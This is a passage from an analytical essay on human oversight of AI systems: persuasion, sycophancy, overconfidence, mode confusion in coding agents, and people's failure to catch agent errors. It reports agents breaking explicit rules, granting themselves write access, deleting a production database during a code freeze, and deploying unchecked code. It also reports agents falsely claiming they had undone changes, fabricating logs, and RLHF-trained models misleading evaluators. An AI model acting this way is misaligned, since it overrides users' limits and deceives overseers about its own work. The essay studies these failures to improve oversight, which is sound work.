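The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per reply and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent.

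Participants mostly did not notice false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The cap changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters most. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when they put both in one model. If that is right, the extra statistics GPT-4 gave the consultants could have persuaded them whether or not the numbers were sound. Bainbridge wrote that a computer must work at a speed people can follow if they are to supervise it, and this seems to apply to its arguments too.

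Still, the 4.6-point lead over debaters is weak evidence of how many users would abandon a justified objection, because persuading a stranger about policy differs from defending one's own work. Most policy questions have no verifiably correct answer, while a user can often check a system's work by running a program or opening a spreadsheet. The participants had no particular reason to be suspicious, but a user who challenges an answer has usually seen something odd. The experimenters also instructed the models to persuade, which an ordinary user of a work assistant does not do.

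Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nobody has found persuasive effects this strong outside the laboratory, and Simon expects that turning them into real influence will be harder. One obstacle is that few voters will spend 14 minutes with a chatbot. Another is that the models' effect on opinion fades, having fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later.

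Neither obstacle protects office workers very well. The consultants' task already required a long session with GPT-4. A person who approves a report or a software change does so minutes after reading the argument for it, when the effect is near its strongest.

### Rewarding answers that look right

Training can teach a model persuasive habits that nobody asked for. In one common stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and further training adjusts the model towards answers that this program scores highly. The ratings are meant to measure quality, but a rater who cannot spot a mistake will reward the answer as if it were correct.

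Suppose, using invented figures, that raters approve 90 percent of right answers with a polished explanation, 60 percent of right answers with a clumsy one, and 75 percent of wrong answers with a polished one. Being right then adds 15 percentage points of approval to a polished answer, while polish adds 30 to a right answer. Training on approval would reward polish twice as strongly as correctness, and would reward a polished wrong answer more than a clumsy right one, even though every rater wanted the truth.

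*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an early experiment on this problem. The researchers trained models to answer questions and write programs, and compared an imperfect reward with an ideal one, which was given only for correct answers and for programs that passed all their tests. With the ideal reward, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the ideal reward did not depend on the quality of the explanations, so these were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark the answers "unsure".

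The researchers concluded that the imperfect reward had taught models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the models were wrong, and that the ideal reward had fewer of these side effects. Approval barely changed when accuracy improved, so it can be a poor guide to accuracy. The ideal reward is hard to use in practice because it needs an answer key. Developers can write tests for a program, but nobody has an answer key for questions like which clothing brand a company should invest in.

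Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers on the consultant study, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are "designed for adoption and stickiness". Training them on approval would be one way to do this. But the consultants worked with a single model, so their exchanges can't show whether it defended itself because of its training, its instructions or the text it first learned from.

Training on approval could also produce the opposite behaviour. A user with a firm opinion may reward agreement, while a user with only a vague doubt may reward a confident defence. A model trained on both kinds of rating might learn to yield to the first user and argue with the second, regardless of who was right.

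### How far a confident phrase goes

Reassurance is the easiest of the four replies to study separately because it has so little content. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed people a hard geography question and only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…". They then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. Each group of 45 bilingual speakers did this in English and in one of French, German or Japanese. Averaged over the four languages, people relied on confidently worded openings 65.42 percent of the time, although they had not seen an answer or any evidence for one.

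Rathi and colleagues separately asked three models several thousand exam questions and measured how often a confidently worded answer was wrong. They then defined overreliance risk as the product of two shares:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

In English, 11.26 percent of GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong, and people relied on 66.34 percent of confident openings. Together, these rates imply that a typical user would rely on 7 or 8 wrong answers out of every 100 confident ones, a risk of 7.47 percent.

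| Language | People rely on confident wording | GPT-4o is wrong when confident | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. This was true in the experiment by design, because the opening words did not reveal the answer. In ordinary use people see the whole reply, so they might notice that it is wrong or be persuaded by the explanation. The two shares also come from different material, trivia for the people and exam questions for the models. The models date from 2024, and the least accurate, a small version of Llama 3.1, had a risk of 25.2 percent in English and 55 percent in Japanese.

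Expressions of doubt do less to prevent overreliance than one might hope. GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, as Japanese speakers often do, but the bilingual participants discounted those hedges and relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely more on answers with no wording about certainty than on emphatic ones, so removing every "definitely" from a model's replies would not solve the problem.

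In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and that adjusting for such wording did not reduce the models' lead. A confident phrase can settle the question for a reader who has nothing else to go on, but in a long exchange the number of claims seems to matter more.

### Giving way when the system was right

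Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Its effect on finding errors is easy to overlook because users who win an argument rarely complain. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that users notice exaggerated agreement but sometimes treat it as ordinary help.

Researchers at the University of Arizona led by Jordan Rodriguez tested how long models hold a correct position. They wrote 100 false statements, from "cheese is green" to the more believable claim that coffee stunts growth, and tried them on seven models. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports*, and the business magazine Inc. Russia summarises it.

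In one experiment, researchers repeated the same false statement up to 50 times in a conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 agreed with 3 of the 100 statements at the start and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Overall, it endorsed the statement in 12.3 percent of its replies, compared with 0.08 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agreement was more common on the less obvious falsehoods, which made up 18 percent of the statements but 23.4 percent of the endorsements.

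In another experiment the researchers argued with the models, using 33 messages that ranged from calm disagreement to insults. Most models gave in less often than they had under plain repetition. ChatGPT 3.5's rate fell to 2.6 percent, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini endorsed false claims in only 0.1 percent of replies. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1 percent to 22.2 percent, but it often replied with sarcasm, so the researchers could not always tell whether it had really agreed.

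These rates are lower than the word "sycophancy" might suggest, but the test was easy in that models have seen a great deal of text about cheese. A user's challenge at work usually concerns something less settled, such as the cause of a bug. All seven models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are better evidence of how widely models differ than of how any current product behaves.

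The researchers also showed the models their own replies that had endorsed false statements and asked them to reconsider. Four models corrected every error, Llama-3-70B corrected 96 percent and ChatGPT 3.5 only 32 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had only four errors to correct. These results don't show that users can rely on asking "Are you sure?", because every reply in the test was wrong, and a model that retracts anything on request would also have scored 100 percent.

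To learn whether asking a model if it is sure helps, researchers have to ask after right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right. When the user asks whether it is sure, it switches 10 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. It ends with 82 right answers (72 it kept and 10 it corrected). Accuracy has barely improved, but the user can put more trust in the answers the model kept, because only 10 of those 82 are wrong, about one in eight, compared with one in five before the user asked.

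Now suppose the model switches 40 percent of its 100 answers, whether they are right or wrong. It keeps 48 right answers and corrects 8 wrong ones, so its accuracy drops from 80 to 56 percent. Of the 60 answers it kept, 12 are wrong, which is still one in five, so the user can't use the model's response to the challenge to judge which answers to trust.

### The captain and the first officer

A junior crew member can see trouble and still defer to a confident captain, as the first officer at Cape Cod did to his employer. A user who drops a sound objection to a model's answer makes a similar mistake for different reasons. The captain hardly ever replied, so he didn't out-argue the first officer, who may have feared for his job. A user can contradict a model or close the window without offending anybody.

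Rank could still play some part if users believe that the model knows more than they do. But the models in the persuasion experiments persuaded people without it, because nobody had told the participants that they were talking to an AI. If users give in to a model, the more likely reasons are the number of claims it makes and the effort of checking them. A model can produce 300 words of argument in a second, which a captain could hardly do and would have little time for on an approach.

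When a model backs down from a correct answer, the roles are reversed. The user is now the captain, and the model is like a first officer who withdraws a correct warning because the captain disapproved. The Cape Cod first officer at least kept making his callouts. A model that never backed down would be no safer, because it would also defend its mistakes, as GPT-4 seems to have done with the consultants.

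A system that argues back may improve the user's thinking, provided the user brings their own knowledge to the argument. Monideepa Tarafdar, who studies how people work with language models, told the Isenberg School of Management that factual accuracy improved most when the model challenged what the user wrote and the user stayed alert to what they already knew while remaining open to changing their mind.

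The Cape Cod first officer could see the descent on his instruments regardless of whether or how the captain replied. A consultant who gets both the sales figures and the defence of them from GPT-4 has no such independent source and would need to check the company's accounts.

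## What does mode confusion look like with a conversational agent?

The consultants who questioned GPT-4 needed to know whether its figures were right. Someone who hands work to an agent also needs to know what the agent can do next, including whether it can change files or only read them, and whether it is working on a practice database or the one customers use. A pilot looks for this kind of information on a panel, but an agent's user has a few settings, a long conversation and what the agent writes about its permissions, and these can contradict one another.

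### Settings and agreements

Some of an agent's modes are settings in the software around the model. Four are common in agents that write code:

- Planning or acting. When planning, the agent reads files and proposes changes. When acting, it makes them.
- Read-only or write access. This can cover a whole project or differ from folder to folder.
- Asking or not asking. The software either stops before each command until the user approves it, or lets the agent carry on.
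- Test or live. The same command deletes practice records in one environment and customers' records in the other.

A setting limits an agent only if the software enforces it. If the software withholds the editing tools during planning, the agent can't edit. If it only adds an instruction such as "do not edit" to the model's input, the agent still can. Both versions could be labeled "plan" on the screen, and a user would see no difference until the agent made an edit despite the instruction.

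Other modes exist only in the conversation. The user writes "leave the payments folder alone" or "nothing goes live until I've looked at it", and the agent agrees, but no setting changes. The rule is a sentence in the text that the model receives each time it generates its next step, along with the code, error messages and everything else in the session. It can lapse when the session becomes too long for the model to take in and the software cuts or summarises the older part. It can also lapse while still in the text, if the model gives more weight to something newer, such as a failing test that a change in the payments folder would fix.

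A model that nearly always follows a rule may still break it during a long session. Suppose, with invented figures, that it breaks the rule at one step in 100 and that the steps are independent. The chance that it follows the rule for 20 steps in a row is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. Over 200 steps, the chance is about 13 percent. Real steps aren't independent, and a model that has followed a rule so far may be more likely to keep following it, but longer sessions still give it more chances to fail.

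In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 problem reports that users had filed on GitHub about 13 AI coding systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human readers confirmed 547 as harmful failures during ordinary work. The most common failure, with 221 cases (40.4 percent), was breaking an explicit instruction. In 89 cases the agent lost track of the state of the session, for example by overriding a rule the user had set earlier. One incident can count in both categories. Because people file reports when something has gone wrong, these figures can't give the share of all sessions in which a rule lapses.

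Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 of the incidents to the model's failure to put the user's constraint ahead of the coding task, which they describe as a bias in its attention mechanism. They may be right, but they relied on users' descriptions of what the agents did, which can't show what happened inside a model.

### The cockpit causes, one by one

According to Sarter and Woods, pilots lost track of the mode because there were many modes, the system changed some of them on its own, it gave weak feedback about the changes, and the same input had different effects in different modes. All of these causes recur with agents, though not always in the same form.

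The number of modes grows quickly: four two-way settings give 16 combinations, and three agreed rules, each either in force or lapsed, raise that to 128. A user only has to know the current combination, but most of the 128 will be rare, and the pilots in the simulator coped well with standard tasks but made mistakes in situations they seldom met. Some agents also pass parts of a job to other agents, which may have their own permissions, so a user who understands the agent in the conversation can still be wrong about its helpers.

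Mittal, Neville and colleagues document complaints about this in *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026). They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums for cases in which an agent had departed from what its user expected, and sorted the 6,623 cases it found into 23 categories. In 42 of the cases, the agent had handed work to other agents without authority or had given them more access than the user allowed.

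Mode changes that the system makes on its own are harder to follow than those in a cockpit. The altitude condition behind the Bangalore accident was obscure, but it was fixed, and a pilot could have learned it from a manual. When an agent starts editing files during a planning session, there may be no such condition to learn. Mittal and colleagues give "making changes while in plan mode" as an example in their definition of agents acting outside their assigned role. The category covers only 52 of the 6,623 cases.

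Related complaints are much more common. In 763 cases the agent departed from the expected course of the work, for example from a plan the user had approved, and in 498 it took on work outside the task. In most products, approving a plan probably only ends the planning stage, leaving the plan as text in the model's input, but users will reasonably assume that the plan now limits what the agent does.

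The share of complaints that were about failures to follow instructions, plans and procedures fell from 31.4 percent in January 2025 to 20.7 percent in June 2026. Models may have become better at following instructions, as Mittal and colleagues suggest. But because these are shares of a total, part of the fall may only reflect a rise over the same period in complaints about agents that waste resources or keep running without making progress.

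The company behind a product can change its modes too. In 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python programs, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* that whether users were right to believe the assistant could run code therefore depended on the product, the date and their subscription. The 737 pilots had a similar problem when their airline flew three versions of the same software.

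### A great deal of feedback, loosely tied to the state

Cockpit feedback was weak because it was terse. Agents and chatbots produce plenty of text, but that text is a poor guide to what the system can do. O'Brien and colleagues examined this in 2023 and 2024 logs from a free chat service that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The service had no tools and could not open web pages, run programs, make images or remember earlier sessions. Language models picked out candidates from 11,429 conversations involving Python code, and the researchers read 754 of them. In 450, the user asked for something that required an ability the service lacked. The most common request was to read web pages, in 221 conversations, and 84 involved running code.

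The model explicitly refused in only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7 percent). In others it gave an answer with a caveat, did a different task, or wrote as if it had done what the user asked. One user wanted a reminder to call someone in two days, and the model replied that it had set one. Another user asked to see the contents of a log file. The model correctly explained that it couldn't see any files, but after repeated requests it made up an example log and the output of a script that read it.

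Whether the model refused seems to have depended partly on how easily it could produce a plausible answer anyway. It refused in 62.9 percent of the conversations where users wanted an image or another non-text output, but in only 25.3 percent of those that required internet access. A text-only service can easily write a plausible summary of a web page it has not read, but it can't produce a picture.

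Users seem to have learned accordingly. The 62 conversations about images came from 62 different internet addresses, so the mistake never recurred from the same address in the sample. Users at 144 addresses presupposed web access, and the mistake recurred in another conversation from 26 of them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people drop a false belief when they see it fail, but also that users who met a refusal may simply have left. The logs can't establish what users believed, since some people type impossible requests to see what will happen. The study is good evidence that the replies often failed to mark the system's limits, and weaker evidence of how many users were confused about them.

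Agents also make the opposite error, acting as if they had less authority than they do. Mittal and colleagues count 204 cases in which an agent misstated the tools it had, such as one that claimed it couldn't send email although a Gmail connection was available. In another 81 cases, the agent kept asking for permission when it should have gone ahead. Users rated both problems among the least serious, presumably because a refusal or needless question is annoying but immediately visible. When an agent exceeds its authority, users may not notice until somebody looks at the files.

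The last cockpit cause, one command with several meanings, also appears in the chat logs. Typing "clear" in a programmer's command window wipes the screen. In five conversations, users tried to reset the chat service this way, usually with that one word. One user did so just after fixing a bug. The model replied "Understood!", offered further help and wished the user happy coding, and the user moved on to a new subject. The model did not explain in any of the five conversations that no such command existed. Any users who thought they had a fresh start were wrong, because the earlier exchange was still part of the model's input and could affect its later answers.

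Telling an agent to "go ahead" causes mode confusion because the phrase can mean that the plan is good, that the agent may take the next step, or that it may do everything without asking again. The mute button on Andre and Degani's remote control had one effect in each mode, which the owner could learn. A model interprets "go ahead" from the surrounding text, and may interpret it differently an hour later.

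### When the agent puts its mode into words

Unlike an autopilot, an agent can also write "ok, I will only propose a change" and then make the change. A cockpit's mode display is tied to the software's settings, but this sentence is not, and writing it doesn't change them. The model is probably somewhat more likely to hold back after writing it, because the promise becomes part of the text it continues from. But the sentence is a prediction the system makes about itself, not a limit on what it can do, and the user has no way of knowing how accurate such predictions are.

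An agent's reply of "understood, I won't touch that folder" may be worse than no reply if it persuades the user to stop looking. A user who got no answer about the payments folder might check it at the end, but one who read this reply has what looks like an answer. People treat the presence of such text as a reason to accept what comes with it, as Kim and colleagues found with explanations.

The clearest examples are in stories that Mittal and colleagues showed to survey participants. In one, a company's coding agent is allowed to read every file but write only in one folder. The user asks for a change to a logging setting, the agent proposes editing a file outside the folder, and the user tells it to suggest the change without making it. The agent answers "ok", uses a command to give itself write access, and overwrites the file. In another story, a user puts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding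 agent, into planning mode, but it still rewrites a file and tries to run several commands.

The language model GPT-5.1 wrote both stories from real complaints. For each category, Mittal and colleagues gave it a set of complaints and asked for three episodes of about 150 words in a user's natural first-person voice, keeping the substance of the failures but changing the wording and any identifying details. The researchers then checked the results. The shorter quotations elsewhere in their paper are paraphrases, labeled as such. The episodes are therefore good evidence of the kind of thing users complain about, but not evidence that a particular agent answered "ok" before breaking its word.

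The planning story also leaves unclear how the agent made unwanted changes. Its narrator had set everything to require approval and kept rejecting the agent's actions, yet had to undo "the couple of changes it slipped in". Either the approval setting failed, which is a software problem, or the narrator approved something without noticing, which is a problem of attention. Because the story is a composite, there is no real witness to ask which occurred.

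### "Only ADD new code"

Al Hasan and Biswas retell a report of 30 September 2025 about one real session with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer wanted the agent to patch a live system on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's machines, and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The developer presumably then believed that the existing files were safe. But the rule existed only in the conversation, and the agent could still write to those files.

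The agent changed wrangler.toml, the system's configuration file, and the system would not start. A list of the files changed since the session began would have shown the breach at once. The version-control program, which keeps successive copies of the files, produces this list without relying on anything the agent writes.

When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had undone the change and that the command "git diff", which lists differences between versions, showed none. The changes were still there. The developer had two reasons to think the file had been restored, the claim that the change was undone and the reported test result, but both came from the agent.

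The agent may have invented the result, but it may also have reported it accurately. By default, "git diff" leaves out changes that have been committed (saved as a new version) or staged for the next commit. If the agent had committed its edit, the command would have returned an empty list even though the file was still changed. The session's command log would distinguish these explanations. To learn whether the file was back to normal, the developer needed to compare it with the copy from before the session.

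The agent then reported that the work was complete and sent the code to the live system before the developer had checked it. It had also added a software library without checking that it would run on Cloudflare's service. The live system crashed, and the developer had to restore an earlier version in an emergency. A trial run on the same service would have revealed the problem. The instruction allowed new code, including the library, so even a perfectly enforced ban on changing old code would not have prevented the crash.

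This is one angry developer's account, without the full session. The task may have required changing the configuration, in which case it conflicted with the instruction and the agent should have stopped and asked. Even so, the developer's errors are familiar from the cockpit. Like the pilots who expected the thrust levers to stay where they had put them, the developer expected a state to persist when nothing was maintaining it. The new element is the agent's false reassurance about the state of the file when the developer challenged it.

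A user in that position also can't trust a record just because it looks authentic. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the agent had fabricated evidence, such as a log or change history, in 53 of the 547 incidents. Users are safer getting output directly from the version-control program than relying on the agent's copy of it in the conversation.

### Replit's database

The best-known case of an agent acting in the wrong mode happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build software by describing what they want. Al Hasan and Biswas, who cite it as one of the incidents that prompted their study, write that the agent deleted a live database after running unauthorised commands during a code freeze, when nobody may change the system.

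The customer was Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was posting daily about the project on X. His screenshots showed the agent admitting that it had acted without permission and explaining that it had "panicked". According to Lemkin, it also told him that the database could not be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and was working on a mode for planning without changing the code. Masad's statement independently supports the deletion and the missing separation, while the account of what the agent wrote rests on Lemkin's posts.

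Several modes were in doubt at once. The freeze was an instruction that nothing outside the model enforced. The separation between development and production seems to have been mainly something people assumed, because the agent could reach the live data from the development side. As with Degani's cruise control, the fault lay in the design, and even a perfect understanding of Replit's product might not have protected Lemkin.

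Unlike most of the misreports in the previous sections, the false statement about recovery made things look worse than they were. It could have discouraged Lemkin from trying the one thing that would help, or led him to overwrite the old data with a hurried reconstruction. It also concerned the abilities of the system around the model, a kind of fact that the chat service in O'Brien and colleagues' logs often got wrong. The agent's remark about panic deserves no more weight than any other post-hoc explanation. It describes what a person might have felt, and Lemkin could not check whether it identified an actual cause of the deletion.

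### When the system takes live for test

The confusion can also be on the system's side. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on an eight-day-old project notes file. It concluded that the project's login process was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild a function that already existed. The project had changed since the notes were written, which the agent could have found out by looking at the live code.

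In 2026, models from several laboratories acted on the systems of real organisations during tests. These actions alone don't establish mode confusion, which here would mean that the model took a live target for a simulated one. A model might attack a real system because its instructions described everything within reach as part of an exercise. It might have evidence that the target was real and continue anyway. Or nothing in its processing might have distinguished real targets from simulated ones, if the task rewarded gaining access regardless of who owned the system. Only the first case is a mistake about the mode, and better labelling of test environments would help with that case but not much with the second.

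To tell them apart, investigators need to know what the model was told about its surroundings, what signs of a real organisation it came across before it acted, and whether its reasoning trace mentions either. The trace is the weakest of these sources because it can be incomplete. If the model refers to the target as a simulation in its trace, that is fair evidence of confusion, though the model could also be using the idea as an excuse.

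### How to measure mode awareness

No published experiment seems to have measured whether users know which mode an agent is in. Mittal and colleagues searched for landmark papers, surveys, benchmarks, workshops and similar work on each of their 23 categories. Only 20 of the 214 items they found concerned agents acting on a user's behalf. For nine categories, the closest established term came from outside AI agent research, including "mode error", from aviation. They warn that their search was surely incomplete, so they may have missed a study.

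The nearest evidence is their survey of 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five of the 23 categories. Users tended to rate the more serious categories of failure as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). Bypassing a security control ranked as the most serious, at 4.24 on a five-point scale, and five of the 17 people who judged it had experienced it. These results are a reasonable warning about where confusion is dangerous, but the survey can miss confusion itself, because a user who never discovered that an agent had left its sandbox would report that it had not happened.

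Asking people to remember doesn't work well either. At the start of the survey, participants described an occasion when an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific failure of the relevant kind. How often they mentioned each category was unrelated to how often they recognised it after reading an example. People would probably be even worse at recalling a mode they had been wrong about for ten minutes without consequences.

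A better test would pause the session. Researchers who study situation awareness have long done this in flight simulators, where they freeze the flight, blank the displays and ask the pilot about the state of the aircraft. With an agent, participants could work for an hour on a realistic programming task. The experimenters would arrange several changes of mode along the way, including a switch from planning to acting, a ban on one folder that the user agrees with the agent early on, a summary that drops the ban from the model's input, and a connection to a database that looks like the test copy. At moments the participant can't predict, the screen would go blank and a few questions would appear:

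- Can the agent change files now, and which ones?
- Will it ask before it runs a command?
- Is the database it can reach the test copy or the live one?
- If you typed "fix the failing tests", how likely is it that the agent would touch the folder you agreed to leave alone?

The settings provide the right answers to the first three questions, but not the last, because the ban exists only as text. To answer that one, the experimenters could copy the frozen session 20 times, give each copy the same instruction, and count how many edit the folder. If six do, the risk is about 30 percent, and a participant who answered 5 percent has badly overestimated how well the agreement holds. Copying the session this way would be impossible with a pilot and an aircraft, and it suits a system whose behaviour varies between runs.

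The most useful experiment would compare ways of telling the user which mode the agent is in. One group would get no statement of the mode, a second would see a fixed display that takes the mode directly from the settings, and a third would read the agent's own sentences about what it will and won't do. In the third group, those sentences would be false at some randomly chosen pauses. If that group did better than the first when the sentences were true but much worse when they were false, fluent mode reports would be causing the confusion that people hope they will reduce.

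The questions would make participants pay more attention to modes, so answers at later pauses would overstate their usual awareness. Some participants should therefore get only one pause, late in the session and without warning. The experimenters should also balance the states across pauses. If the agent has write access at 15 of 20 pauses, someone who always answers "yes, it can change files" will be right three times in four without knowing the mode.

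## Do people still catch errors when an agent reports on its own work?

A user who has lost track of an agent's mode can still find its mistakes by examining its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find mistakes this way by having 36 people write programs with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that nothing on the screen pointed to. The defect was still there at the end in 43 of 71 such cases, usually after the participant had checked the code in some way.

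### Six short programs

Each participant did six Python tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or working out what each member owes. For each task they asked the agent to write one function, and the agent put its code into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reread the requirements and question the agent. The work had to pass automatic checks, whose contents they could not see, before they could submit it. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee a correct solution.

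In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect that broke one requirement but passed the checks. In the last two, the failure was visible because the checks failed and a comment beside them described the problem. Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks, one of each kind per round. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had actually performed.

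One task was to total each member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The defective code ignored refunds too. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not.

### Where the checking stopped

One participant recorded nothing on a final task, which left 71 silent-defect cases. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each.

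| Stage reached | Cases | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Some checking beyond the required pass | 65 | 92% |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 | 62% |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39 percent. According to the paper's text, they fixed both by reading and editing the code by hand, but according to a caption, one was fixed through a generic check.

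People failed most often when choosing what to check. In 23 of the 43 failures, they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" the code without naming anything to look for. In six, they did no extra checking. In five others, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant, and in the remaining four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

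Most of these failures are omission errors like those that cockpit researchers described. One participant said that after the example tests and the required checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that mixed upper and lower case was in the requirements but not in the supplied example, tested it, and found that the code failed.

People found some defects much more often than others. Nine of 12 fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a version of the timetable task in which the agent had merged back-to-back classes by using "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The overall figure of 39 percent applies to these six defects and is therefore weak evidence of how many real defects developers miss.

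More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six self-described beginners fixed 16.7 percent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and the seven advanced ones 57.1 percent. The beginners' figure is rough because it represents two defects out of 12, but the trend across the groups was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and people who often delegated long tasks to them were no more thorough than people who seldom did. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

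### Confident either way

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They answered 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where the defect remained. This is a percentage of cases rather than people because 16 participants fixed one silent defect and left the other in place. In a few of the 34 cases, participants may have seen the defect and wrongly believed they had repaired it.

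Participants' confidence was not a useful sign of whether they were right, because it was not clearly higher when they were. In the first round it averaged 4.30 for solutions they had fixed and 4.12 for those they had not. In the second round the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. On the timetable task that only one person in 12 got right, it averaged 4.08.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were somewhat related to whether they fixed the defect. Of the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, 10 rated themselves higher on the task where they succeeded, and only one rated themselves lower. But finding a bug may itself have made people feel they had checked thoroughly. Participants also spent more time on the tasks where they dealt with the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on those where they missed it, but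 some of the extra time must have gone to the repair.

Detection rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second. More than nine in ten participants had already done some extra checking in the first round, so they did not check more often in the second. But more of their checks were relevant to the task (63 percent of cases, up from 50), and they recognised the defect much more often (54 percent, up from 31). By then they had seen that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, and one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions." Practice may account for part of the gain. Developers at work seldom get a prompt, complete list of what they missed, so the second round probably shows people at their most suspicious. Even so, their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

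### What a visible failure does

Older research, starting with the 1993 monitoring experiments, suggests that people relax while a machine works well and pay attention again when it visibly fails. The 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described both reactions. One checked a system's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and stopped. Another found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it".

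In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. That one success may have been enough to undo the warning from the earlier failure.

There are reasons to doubt this account. The 11 cases come from only six people, who may have been worse at catching defects. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 14 of 36, or 39 percent. If the warning had merely worn off, detection should have returned to about that level instead of falling far below it. With a true rate of 39 percent, one success or none in 11 independent attempts would happen about 3 or 4 percent of the time, but attempts by the same person are not independent. The baseline is also imperfect, because everybody had already seen a failure by the second round.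 Across all cases after a visible failure, people fixed between 37 and 40 percent, depending on which of the paper's counts is used, which is no improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

The experiment also could not reproduce the condition that matters most in the older work, a long period of reliable operation. The agent's first answer was wrong in four of the six tasks, and the screen displayed the failure in one of every three tasks. Participants accepted defective code from an agent with a poor record, so complacency built up over months of success can't explain their misses. As in cockpits, though, they did respond to a failure displayed on the screen, and they read more into a routine success signal than it could show.

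The study cannot show whether the agent's fluent messages made errors harder to catch, because every participant worked with an agent that replied in sentences. No group received the same code and the same passing checks from a program that wrote nothing. The passing checks misled people most plainly, and any machine with a green light could have given that signal. Language may have contributed by offering an easy substitute for a test. One participant had mostly pasted in the instructions and asked the agent to handle the edge cases, meaning the unusual inputs that often break a program. That felt like verification but left the agent to choose what to test.

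### Approving the next command

Many coding agents ask before they run a command, so the person monitoring them must approve or reject requests dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to present human review as weak.

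The 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show inattention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful person will approve the other 999. A rejected plan also does not always mean that the user found a mistake, since people often want something different.

The same Anthropic article describes a more informative experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and at some point in each session it replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This experiment resembles the monitoring experiments more closely than the Python study does, because testers faced a long series of harmless requests before the dangerous one.

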